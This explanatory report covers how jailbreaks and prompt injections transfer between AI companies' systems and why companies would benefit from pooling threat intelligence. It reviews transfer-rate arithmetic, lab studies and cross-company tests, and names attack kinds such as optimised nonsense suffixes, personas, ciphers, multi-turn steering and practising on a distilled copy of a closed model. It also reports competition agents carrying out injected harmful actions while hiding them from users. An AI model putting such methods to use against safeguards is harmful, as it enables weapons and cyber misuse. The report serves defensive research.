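# Sharing threat intelligence across the AI industry to estimate how attacks transfer between systems

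## What attack transferability and threat intelligence mean

Attack transferability is the extent to which an attack that works against one AI system also works against another. Several companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, offer AI systems to the public that have similar capabilities and refuse similar requests, such as requests for help with building a weapon. Some people try to get around these refusals, and each company sees the attempts on its own system and records which ones succeed. Many of these attacks may also work on other companies' systems, but no company can work out how many from its own records alone.

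Threat intelligence is information that defenders gather about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit. The practice is older and more mature in computer security than in AI. If AI companies pooled their threat intelligence, someone could start counting the attacks that appear in more than one company's records.

### Attacks, safeguards and what counts as success

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system so that it does what its safeguards should prevent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly these terms, with instructions for building weapons as its example. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone else, who hides instructions in content the system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against the user's wishes. People sometimes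 use the terms loosely. Forbes (2025), for example, described a technique for getting models past their own safeguards as a form of prompt injection, although it fits the definition of a jailbreak better.

Safeguards are the measures that stop misuse of a system once it is in use. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems by attacking them, describes the common kinds. Companies train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor conversations to catch harmful output before the user sees it, ban malicious users, and watch for attacks spreading on the internet.

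The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the forbidden result from a given system. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which presents a standard test from the industry consortium MLCommons, points out that researchers have no common definition of success. Some count any answer that is not an outright refusal, others require a real attempt at answering, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful purpose. The same attack can score very differently under these three rules. Some systems also give harmful answers to plain requests with no attack. Across the eight models in the MLCommons test, this happened 11.08% of the time, compared with 18.65% under attack, so a good part of the raw success rate did not come from the attacks.

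Chance also affects whether a jailbreak appears to transfer, because an AI system can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, therefore took ten answers to every prompt and scored each from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. They call the average score the strength of the jailbreak, and they count the jailbreak as working on a target model if the highest of the ten scores reaches 0.5. An attacker can usually retry, so the highest score seems a more realistic test of success than the average. Taking the highest score also greatly increases the number of jailbreaks counted as working, since one that works one time in ten has a 10% chance of succeeding in a single trial but about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent trials.

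### The transfer rate

The source is the system on which somebody found an attack, and the target is the other system on which they try it. The transfer rate from system A to system B is the share of the attacks working on A that also work on B:

T(A→B) = P(works on B | works on A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody tries the same 1,000 attacks on both systems.

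| | Works on B | Fails on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on A | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Fails on A | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 200 attacks that work on A, 40 also work on B, so T(A→B) is 20%. Of the 50 that work on B, the same 40 work on A, so T(B→A) is 80%. The second rate is four times the first only because four times as many attacks work on A as on B. For any two targets tested on the same set of attacks, T(B→A) divided by T(A→B) equals A's attack success rate divided by B's.

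A transfer rate also needs to be compared with chance. If success on A had no bearing on success on B, 5% of the attacks that worked on A would still work on B, because 5% of all attacks do. The 20% in the example is four times that, so knowing that an attack worked on A is evidence that it will work on B. An 80% transfer rate would be much weaker evidence if 75% of all attacks worked on the target system.

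In practice, each company knows at best its own total. Even if both had faced these same 1,000 attacks, A would know only its total of 200 and B only its total of 50, so the overlap could be anything from 0 to 50. T(A→B) could then be anywhere between 0 and 25%, and T(B→A) anywhere between 0 and 100%. The actual uncertainty is greater because the two companies face different attacks.

Not all researchers calculate transfer rates the same way. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak transferable if it produces harmful behaviour in both models, and they describe their rate as conditional on success against the source. But their formula divides the number of requests that produced harmful behaviour in both models by the number of all harmful requests tested. Applied to the table above, it would give 40 out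 of 1,000, or 4%, in both directions. It matches the conditional rate only if every attack in the sample worked on the source.

Angell and colleagues report a different measure, a score for how well an attack's strength on one model predicts its success on another. They average the score over both directions because they compare it with the similarity between the two models, which is the same in either direction. This is reasonable for their question, but a company that wants to know its own exposure needs a separate score for each direction.

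When there are more than two systems, the results go into a transfer matrix, a table of the transfer rates for every ordered pair. Six systems would need 30 entries, and 20 would need 380. Every entry depends on which attacks were tested, so "the transfer rate" between two systems is shorthand for the rate over a stated collection of attacks. Cai and colleagues tested the same models with two attack-generating programs and built a matrix for each. The highest entry was 0.88 for one program and 0.53 for the other.

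### Universal and transferable attacks

A universal jailbreak works for many kinds of forbidden request on one system. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's testing, compares it to a recipe that an attacker can reuse to get harmful and accurate information, unlike a trick that once made a model say something toxic. A transferable attack works on more than one system. An attack can have either property without the other. For example, a recipe that exploits a quirk of one company's monitoring might work for every topic on that company's system but fail on all others. A phrasing that gets one forbidden answer out of five companies' systems might be useless for any other request.

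Sources often blur universality and transferability. The UK institute uses "universal" only for attacks that work across a broad range of requests on a given model. The Forbes article describes a technique as "universal, transferable" and says it works on nearly every major model, whichever company made it, so "universal" seems to cover breadth across companies there too. The difference matters when reading test results. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested up to the end of 2025, but a different attack could have worked on each system, so the finding doesn't show how often attacks transfer.

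### The model and the system around it

An AI model is the trained program that turns a prompt into an answer. A deployed system is one or more models together with whatever the company adds around them, such as the chat interface, filters and monitoring. Cai and colleagues describe two places to put a filter. A pre-model guard reads the prompt and can block it before it reaches the model. A post-model guard reads the prompt and the finished answer together, which makes hidden intent easier to spot, but the model has to write the answer first, which takes time and computing power.

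An attack on a deployed system has to get past all of these layers, and it may transfer at one layer but not at another. Two models might both answer a disguised request, while a filter on the second system recognises the disguise. The UK institute notes that a capable model may understand a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot read, so the two together can fail even where the model alone would be no easier to attack. Any system with the same mismatch would have the same weakness, even if its main model were quite different.

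Most laboratory work uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and often tests them without filters. The resulting transfer rates describe models, and it is hard to say whether they also describe commercial systems. *JailBound* (2026), which transferred jailbreaks from one open-weight model to many targets, found the lowest transfer to the closed systems of Anthropic and OpenAI. Better-trained models or better filters could explain this, and the experiment could not separate the two. An outside tester usually sees only that the attack failed. The company knows which layer stopped it, which is one reason company records would be more useful for an estimate than outside tests alone.

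A transfer rate also applies only to the versions of the two systems that were tested, and a company can change a filter without changing the model's name. Maple and colleagues sometimes failed to reproduce published success rates. One explanation they offer is that some of the attacks are several years old and newer models resist them better.

### What threat intelligence contains

The most direct kind of threat intelligence about AI systems is the text of attacks. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to exchange safety information, and its *Progress Update* mentions collections of jailbreaks among the things they have shared. A company that receives this text can run it against its own system to see whether the attacks work.

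Indicators are traces that let a defender recognise an attack or an attacker, such as an account detail or network address that turns up repeatedly. Actor profiles describe who the attackers are, what they want and how they tend to work. Incident accounts describe what happened in a particular case. OpenAI has published a series of incident accounts since February 2024. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists phishing, malware development and influence campaigns among the tactics they describe. Anthropic's accounts also cover how the company detected the misuse and what it did about it, according to the Future of Life Institute's later 2025 edition.

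Indicators can reveal that the same people are attacking two companies, but not whether their method works on both. Companies can test that by sharing attack text. If A shares the text of its 200 successful attacks and B tries them all, B learns T(A→B). To tell whether a T(A→B) of 20% is more than chance, B also needs to know how often attacks that failed on A succeed on B. Threat intelligence rarely includes failed attacks because they don't look like threats.

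### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often confuse three activities that pass on information about attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes them roughly as follows.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once somebody has identified an incident |
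| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies, which receive the reports | The company's own teams and the affected parties |

Suppose a company discovers that somebody has used a jailbreak on its system to get serious help with a cyberattack. Blocking the method and searching the logs for other uses is incident response. If the event meets a legal definition, notifying the authority that the law names is incident reporting. Telling other companies how the jailbreak works, so that they can check their own systems, is information sharing. The company could have shared this even if its own testers had found the jailbreak and nobody had misused it.

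Much of the evidence on transfer would come from attacks that a company's testers find or a filter stops halfway. These are at most near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The forum argues that voluntary sharing suits near misses better than mandatory reporting does, and that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report. Its members are the companies that would have such duties, so the argument serves their interests, though that does not make it wrong. Terms also vary. Bengio and colleagues use "incident reporting" for documenting and sharing any case in which an AI system failed or someone misused it in a potentially harmful way, which includes much of what the forum calls information sharing.

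### Decisions that depend on the estimate

Companies can use transfer rates to decide whom to warn about an attack. In the invented example, an attack found on B has an 80% chance of working on A, so a company that finds one has a strong reason to tell A's developer. An attack found on A has a 20% chance of working on B, which may still justify a warning if the attack unlocks something dangerous. Warning everybody increases the risk of a leak, since each additional holder of a working attack could leak it.

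How urgently a weakness needs repair also depends on whether attacks transfer. When an attack on a rival's system becomes public, a company has to decide how soon to test its own. The UK institute's tests give an idea of how much time a ready-made attack can save. Its experts broke one system in ten minutes with a publicly known method, but breaking a system released six months later took them more than seven hours and required a new method. Maple and colleagues list transferability among the things to weigh before publishing a weakness, along with its severity and whether anyone can patch it. They consider attacks that transfer to open-weight models especially dangerous because nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

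Before releasing a new system, a company can test it with known attacks on other systems. If many of them work, the company has a reason to delay the release. The strength of that reason depends on marginal risk, which is the risk the release would add to what existing systems already pose. A delay prevents less harm than the transfer rate alone suggests if the same attacks already get the same help from systems on the market. The same transfer rate is more concerning if the new system is much more capable.

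The hardest of these judgements is how much one company's strong safeguards improve safety while other companies' safeguards are weak. This is the present situation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found two leading models robust to every common jailbreak it tried and two others vulnerable to numerous universal ones. The simplest way for an attacker to exploit a weak system is to use it instead of a strong one, in which case transfer does not matter. The UK institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems are still useful because they delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare.

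An attacker can also practise on the weak system and use what works against the strong one, and in this case the transfer rate is the right measure. In the example, an attacker who tries attacks on B at random succeeds about once in 20 attempts. An attacker who first tests them on A, and tries only those that work there, succeeds about once in five, so B's monitoring has a quarter as many chances to detect the attacker before a success. Attackers can find 40 of the 50 attacks that break B by testing on A, where B's owner cannot see them.

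## Laboratory experiments on attacks that carry over between models

### A short history

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that attacks developed on one model can work on another. They used an automated search to find strings of text, mostly nonsense to a human reader, that made open-weight models answer harmful requests. The search needs a model's parameters, so outsiders cannot run it on a closed model. They ran it on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and then tried the strings on closed ones. According to Cai and colleagues, the success rates were more than 85% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.

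Later researchers could not repeat this reliably. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies in which jailbreaks did not consistently work on models other than the one they were made for. In a February talk, Angell (2026) said that most current models recognize the nonsense strings and refuse.

Attacks through images transferred less well. Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, and an attacker can alter a picture so that the model answers requests it would otherwise refuse. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* reports that these image jailbreaks do not transfer between vision-language models, even though text jailbreaks transfer between language models, and altered pictures that fool one image classifier (a program that only labels pictures) also fool others.

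### Attack strength and model similarity

These results did not explain why attacks transfer. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) tested two possible predictors of transfer, how strong an attack is on the source model and how similar the source and target models are internally. The paper is the published version of the 2025 study whose scoring method the previous section described.

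In one experiment, researchers applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests from a public test set. They gave the resulting prompts to 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Another AI model scored ten answers from each model to each prompt, about two million in total. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores for the ten answers included both the lowest and the highest possible.

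To measure similarity, they used harmless prompts. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation of the prompt, and prompts that the model treats as alike get similar numbers. Angell describes the procedure in the talk. The team fed the same prompts to both models and read off the representations at the same relative depth. For each prompt they found its nearest neighbours, meaning the other prompts with the closest representations, and then compared the two models' neighbours. If N_A(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of prompt i in model A, the usual form of this measure is

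s(A, B) = average over all prompts i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

A similarity of 0.3 means the two models have 30% of the neighbours in common. The measure doesn't compare the raw numbers, so it works for models with different sizes and vocabularies.

Angell says in the talk that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer. No pair of models had high similarity and low transfer, and the correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Pairs from the same family were more similar than pairs from different families, as expected, since they often share training data or learned from one another. But they may also share safety training, which could cause transfer even if similarity plays no role.

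The researchers therefore made some models more alike through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers. The students saw their teachers' answers to harmless prompts only. To preserve their safeguards, the training data also included 5,120 refusals that the students had written themselves. Similarity rose most between a Gemma 2 teacher and a Qwen 2.5 student, from 0.28 to 0.42. Two other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These changes are sizeable because the team rarely saw a similarity above 0.5 between any two models. Distilling one Llama model into a smaller one barely changed their similarity, perhaps because they were already as similar as they could get.

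After distillation, attacks that worked on the student worked on the teacher more often. This held in all three pairs and for every definition of a strong attack that the team tried, from an average score of 0.5 to 0.9. It also held for new attacks optimised against the distilled student. If the result generalises, an attacker could ask a closed model only harmless questions, train an open model on the answers, and practise attacks on the copy. Nothing suspicious would appear in the company's monitoring until the final attack.

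It is less certain how much of this is due to similarity. The 2025 version of the abstract described distillation as "causally" increasing transfer, but the published version uses "systematically" instead. The weaker claim seems right, because similarity rose sharply at the start of training and then levelled off, while transfer kept rising. The researchers attribute this to measuring similarity at only one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. Another possible explanation is that the experiment counts only attacks that are strong on the student. If the extra refusals made the student harder to break, the attacks that still got through would be better ones, and they would transfer more often even if similarity had stayed the same.

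A listener at Angell's talk raised a different objection, that a model has almost the same representations of harmless prompts before and after refusal training but responds very differently to harmful requests. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a harder test, so finding any correlation with them is a stronger result. That is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it doesn't help much with prediction, because two companies could have similar models and very different refusal training.

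Attack strength, the other predictor, also has a confounder. The MLCommons test showed that some harmful requests get an answer from many models without any attack. Such requests will look like strong attacks on the source model and successful transfers to the target.

### Which kinds of attack transfer

Angell and colleagues also found that persona attacks transfer far more often than attacks that encode the request in a cipher. They suggest that attacks in natural language exploit something the models have in common, while cipher attacks depend on the quirks of one model.

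Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison by attack type in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey with its own experiments. They used 13 attack methods to make prompts against four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B), then tried the prompts on three targets (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). The table shows seven of the 13 methods. The first column of numbers is the average success rate on ten models when the attacker works on each model directly.

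| Kind of attack | Direct success (%) | Success after transfer (%) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised text combined with a written template | 57.7 | 43.4 | 0.46 |
| Persuasion | 48.6 | 35.8 | 0.90 |
| Harmful request disguised as a harmless task | 66.6 | 32.3 | 0.43 |
| Gradual steering over several turns | 61.4 | 30.6 | 0.62 |
| Variations on stock templates | 52.2 | 7.8 | 0.31 |
| Small random edits to the text | 18.1 | 4.1 | 0.42 |
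| Cipher | 27.4 | 3.7 | 0.14 |

The highest average transfer rate was 43.4%, and the cipher attack had the lowest, which fits what Angell and colleagues found. An attack's success rate when aimed directly at a model doesn't reliably predict how well it transfers. Variations on stock templates worked about half the time when used directly, but only 7.8% of the time when transferred.

The transfer figures are not transfer rates in the sense used here, because Xu and colleagues count every prompt they made for the source, including those that failed there. Their transfer ratio is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. It does put a ceiling on the transfer rate, since the attacks that work on both models cannot outnumber those that work on the target:

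T(A→B) = P(works on both) / P(works on A) ≤ P(works on B) / P(works on A)

For the attack at the top of the table, the true transfer rate is therefore at most about 46% on average.

Three methods outside the table had average ratios above 1, the highest being 2.62, meaning they worked more often on the targets than on the models they were made for. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source is better protected than the target. The method with the ratio of 2.62 succeeded on only 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their direct tests, so even modest success on a weaker model would give a very large ratio. A well-protected company's logs may therefore contain many failed attacks that would work on another company's system. A transfer rate leaves these attacks out, as would a company that shared only its successful attacks.

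### Why some attacks fail to transfer

Lin and colleagues argue that many attacks fail on other models because they fit the source model too closely. They removed one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a request about building a bomb and measured how much each removal changed the model's interpretation of the intent. In a Llama 2 model without safety training, every word mattered about equally. In the version with safety training, the word "bomb" accounted for 37% of the effect.

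When an optimised nonsense string was added, it took 63% of the source model's focus and each word of the request fell to 7% or 8%, which made the harmful intent hard to detect. On a larger Llama 2 model, the same string took only 35%, and the words of the request got nearly twice as much weight as on the source model, so the larger model could recognise the request and refuse. An attack written in ordinary language showed a similar drop, from 67% to 43%. When the researchers swapped the two halves of the nonsense string, its share on the source model fell from 63% to 40%. The string seems to work only as an exact sequence tuned to one model.

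This explanation is plausible, but the measurements behind it come from one request and two sizes of the same model. They show that focus and refusal change together, but don't establish that one causes the other. Attacks should also transfer most easily between two sizes of the same model, so it is odd to use that pair to explain why attacks fail on closed models.

Lin and colleagues then built an attack meant to avoid overfitting. They rate its transferability as high, and that of the two older kinds of attack they compare it with as moderate. If they are right, transfer is low today partly because of how people have been making attacks, and an attacker who wants an attack to transfer can optimise for that.

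The best explanation for the failure of image attacks is that transfer depends on where an attack enters the model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), an earlier version of the paper on the image puzzle, proves this for a simple case in which two networks compute the same output from every input but represent the inputs differently inside. An attack that changes the input must work on both networks, but an attack that changes the internal representation of one may do nothing to the other. Consistent with the proof, experimental attacks on the internal representations of language models broke the models they targeted but failed to transfer.

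Image attacks behave like the internal kind of attack. Text reaches a language model as tokens from a fixed list, but an image first passes through a component that each developer trains separately, so two models can represent the same image quite differently. Image attacks did transfer when these components produced similar enough results. Consistent with this, Lin (2025) concludes in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* that image jailbreaks tend to rely on features specific to one model.

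This may still be consistent with the finding that similarity also matters for text attacks. Real models do not compute identical outputs, and their internal similarity may simply indicate how similarly they behave.

Other researchers have tried to explain transfer by studying how models refuse requests. Several open models have a refusal direction, a pattern of activity that is strong when the model refuses and weak when it complies. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the transfer of nonsense strings depended on how strongly the plain request activated the refusal direction, how far the string pushed the model away from it, and how much the string changed the model's activity in unrelated directions. Similarity in meaning between requests was only a weak predictor. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding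 Jailbreak Success*, found that a correction derived from one class of jailbreaks also weakened other, different classes. Different attacks may therefore exploit the same internal mechanism, which would help to explain why an attack that exploits it on one model often works on another.

Transfer should be easiest to predict between models that share an ancestor. *One Leak Away* (2025) examines fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further. The researchers trained a simple predictor on the internal representations of a Llama 2 model and used it to predict which attacks would work on a fine-tuned descendant it had not seen. *One Leak Away* reports accuracy of around 75% or higher from about the 15th layer onward. Whether that is good depends on how many of the attacks transferred, because always guessing the more common outcome can also give high accuracy. Still,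 the result suggests that a company building on a public model should expect to inherit some of its weaknesses, and that an attacker can partly work out which ones.

### Using transfer to detect attacks

Cai and colleagues used transfer as a defence. If a jailbreak made for a large model also affects small ones, a company can first try each prompt on a small, cheap model and check whether the output is harmful.

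Researchers generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three large open-weight models, then ran the prompts on six small models with 125 million to one billion parameters. Many attacks transferred only some of the time, but ordinary prompts almost never produced a harmful answer from a small model, so even a few harmful answers suggested an attack. A detector needs only this difference, so it can work even when attacks transfer less often than an attacker would want.

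In the finished design, a small model writes 20 draft answers to each prompt. The system blocks the prompt if a safety classifier, LlamaGuard 2, flags more than 15% of the drafts (at least four) as unsafe. Otherwise the prompt goes to the large model. The user never sees the drafts, so their quality hardly matters.

Compared with the same classifier reading only the prompt, the draft method cut the rate of missed attacks by 32.4% on average. The reduction was 57% for optimised nonsense strings but under 8% for a method that produces more readable prompts. Compared with letting the large model answer and then checking the answer, the average improvement was 17.38%, with a standard deviation of 44.65%, so the draft method probably did worse in some of the combinations tested. The drafts took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds, while checking a finished answer took up to 334 seconds.

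The system let through 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the classifier that reads only prompts. These were general questions on writing, reasoning and knowledge. Harmless questions about poisons or computer viruses would be a harder test, because a small model with weak safety training might give alarming replies to many of them. An attacker who knows about the defence could also look for prompts that work on the large model but not on the small one. Cai and colleagues think that differences in vocabulary between the models make this difficult. But the cipher results suggest that some attacks already work only on the large model, since a small model may not understand the code.

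### From laboratory models to commercial systems

All three targets in Xu and colleagues' transfer experiment and all 20 models in the similarity study were open-weight. The filters on a commercial system could change which attacks transfer best. In separate tests of several defences, Xu and colleagues found that a LlamaGuard filter stopped more than 99% of the otherwise successful attempts with the attack at the top of the table, but only about a third of those with persuasion. If the filter worked equally well on transferred attacks, the top attack's transfer success rate would fall from 43% to almost zero and persuasion's from 36% to about 24%, reversing their ranking. Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers because they think distillation will keep exposing safeguards that exist only in the model's training.

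The choice of judge can also change the measured success rate by more than the difference between many attacks. When Xu and colleagues compared automated judges with human ones, a single AI model giving yes-or-no verdicts put the attack success rate 11.66 percentage points away from the human figure. LlamaGuard was off by 8.33 points, and a panel of AI judges by only 0.34. Some judges classified answers as harmful just because they opened agreeably. Such errors are especially bad for estimates of transfer, because the same prompt can draw the same agreeable but empty answer from two models, and the judge will then record a successful attack on both.

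Results also go out of date quickly. None of the models that Xu and colleagues attacked directly came out after 2025. Results also varied widely between models from the same developer. The attack that transferred best succeeded on 96% of requests to a small Qwen 2.5 model, none to the closed Qwen 2.5-Max, and 95% to the later Qwen3 235B. Those were direct attacks, so they are not evidence of transfer, but they show that a model's family is a poor guide to its safeguards. Testing the companies' own services avoids some of these problems.

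Much of the information that would improve a prediction is available only to developers. They know what data they trained on, whether one model learned from another's answers, which filters were running on a given day and which attempts failed. They can also read the internal representations of their closed models, which are needed to calculate the similarity measure.

Two companies could calculate it without showing each other their models. Each would run an agreed set of harmless prompts through its own model and share only the list of nearest neighbours for each prompt. The lists would reveal something about how the models organise information, but no parameters, customer data or working attacks. On present evidence the result would be a rough guide at best, but it could help the companies decide which pairs of systems to test first.

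## Tests of the same attacks on several companies' systems

Axios, in *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), reported that a prompt that had made ChatGPT produce graphic images also worked on Grok, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. The security company Mindgard found both weaknesses. This shows that an attack can transfer between two companies' systems, but it doesn't give a transfer rate, because nobody has counted the prompts that worked on ChatGPT and failed on Grok. Measuring the rate requires trying a fixed set of attacks on every system and recording the failures too. Two organisations outside the big AI companies have done this on a large scale.

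### FAR.AI's test of four systems

*AI Security Leaderboard* describes how FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, tested Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) and Grok 4.5 in June and July 2026. The researchers collected 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, and the others add something, such as a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million valid ones, and one experienced tester put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work. Neither set was tuned to a particular system.

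The researchers tested the attacks with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. FAR.AI counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least three quarters of the requests in at least one domain. Running every attack with every request on four systems would have taken more than two million prompts, so the researchers worked in rounds. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain, tried those that worked at least half the time on 24 more, and ran only the attacks that passed the second round on all 72.

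An answer counted as a success if automated judges found that it complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. The researchers compared these verdicts with human verdicts on 600 answers. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, so the counts below are probably too low.

| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Total | Cost of finding one by random search |
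|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. For Claude and GPT, they are statistical lower bounds on what such an attacker would spend before finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists. In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says that these two systems withstood the attacks in the test but warns that this does not certify them as secure.

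Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, replied that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection has merit, because FAR.AI checked whether the answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Companies also disagree about severity. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave says that one developer declined to work on a kind of jailbreak that another treated as top priority. The industry's common rating scale is still a draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. But severity cannot explain why the same attacks, carrying the same requests, produced 249 universal jailbreaks on Gemini and none on Claude or GPT.

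The results also differed by domain. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, and found none on Gemini using random search. When the researchers sent the biological requests without an attack, Gemini's service rejected at least 97% and Grok's more than 80% before the model began to answer. Neither service rejected any of the requests about explosives or cyberattacks at that stage. An attack that transfers from Grok to Gemini for explosives may therefore fail for biology, so anyone reporting a transfer rate between two systems should also state the domain.

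### What the totals leave open

FAR.AI ran all 1,500 attacks on each of the four systems in the opening round, under slightly different conditions. It tested Gemini about two weeks before the others, and it ran Claude and GPT at a lower reasoning setting in that round. Less reasoning usually makes a model easier to break, so the lower setting did not favour Claude and GPT.

A transfer matrix for four systems has 12 entries. Four are zero because no attack that was universal on Grok or Gemini was universal on Claude or GPT. The six rates from Claude or GPT to another system are undefined because no attack worked on either. The totals give only limits on the other two rates, from Grok to Gemini and from Gemini to Grok.

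If a attacks work on one system and b on the other, out of N tried on both, then the number n that work on both satisfies

max(0, a + b − N) ≤ n ≤ min(a, b)

Of the 1,500 attacks, 448 succeeded on Grok and 249 on Gemini, so anywhere from 0 to 249 could have worked on both. Treating the random and expert attacks separately narrows this range. Of the 500 expert attacks, 385 succeeded on Grok and 231 on Gemini. These add up to 616, which is 116 more than 500, so at least 116 expert attacks must have worked on both. Between 0 and 18 random attacks could also have worked on both. The total overlap is therefore between 116 and 249 attacks, which puts T(Grok→Gemini) between 26% and 56% and T(Gemini→Grok) between 47% and 100%.

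These ranges are too wide to show whether success on one system predicts success on the other. Of the expert attacks, 77% worked on Grok. If success on Gemini had no bearing on success on Grok, 77% of the expert attacks that worked on Gemini, or about 178, would also work on Grok. The actual share could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, so the attacks that worked on Gemini could be better or worse than average against Grok. Even an attack that worked on both systems may be universal for chemistry on one and for cyberattacks on the other.

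The public paper does not give results for each attack, which would show how many worked on both weak systems. It does report how much some single techniques raised the attack success rate on each system. Three helped on both systems in all domains, and three others had mixed effects. But every attack combines several techniques, so these averages do not show how many complete attacks worked on both. FAR.AI sent an unredacted version to the companies before publication and offers it on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. It has good reason to withhold the details of working attacks, but it could publish the number that worked on both systems in each domain without helping anyone build one.

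### Competitions that replayed successful attacks

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which people win money for breaking AI models whose names they cannot see. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long competition in spring 2025 that targeted AI agents, systems that act for a user through tools such as email or a shop's ordering system. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 of the attempts succeeded. Prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks in which the participant was the user.

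The organisers then chose up to five strong attacks for each combination of model and scenario and tried them on the other models. Attacks that succeeded against robust models usually worked on weaker ones too. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, tended to share weaknesses. In a talk later that year, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) said that 15% to 50% of attacks also work on other models.

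*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of a later competition, which covered only prompt injection. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others, except for scenarios that needed image support, which some models lacked. The table gives part of the resulting transfer matrix.

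| Model on which participants found the attacks | Attacks replayed | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (repeat on the source) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | more than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

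Attacks transferred easily from robust models to weak ones but rarely in the other direction. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit something fundamental in how models follow instructions to work on a robust model, while simpler tricks are enough for a weak one. Part of the asymmetry arises because few attacks of any origin work on a robust model. But the attacks found on Opus 4.5 also seem to be unusually strong. At least 44% of them worked on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, compared with 16% of the whole collection.

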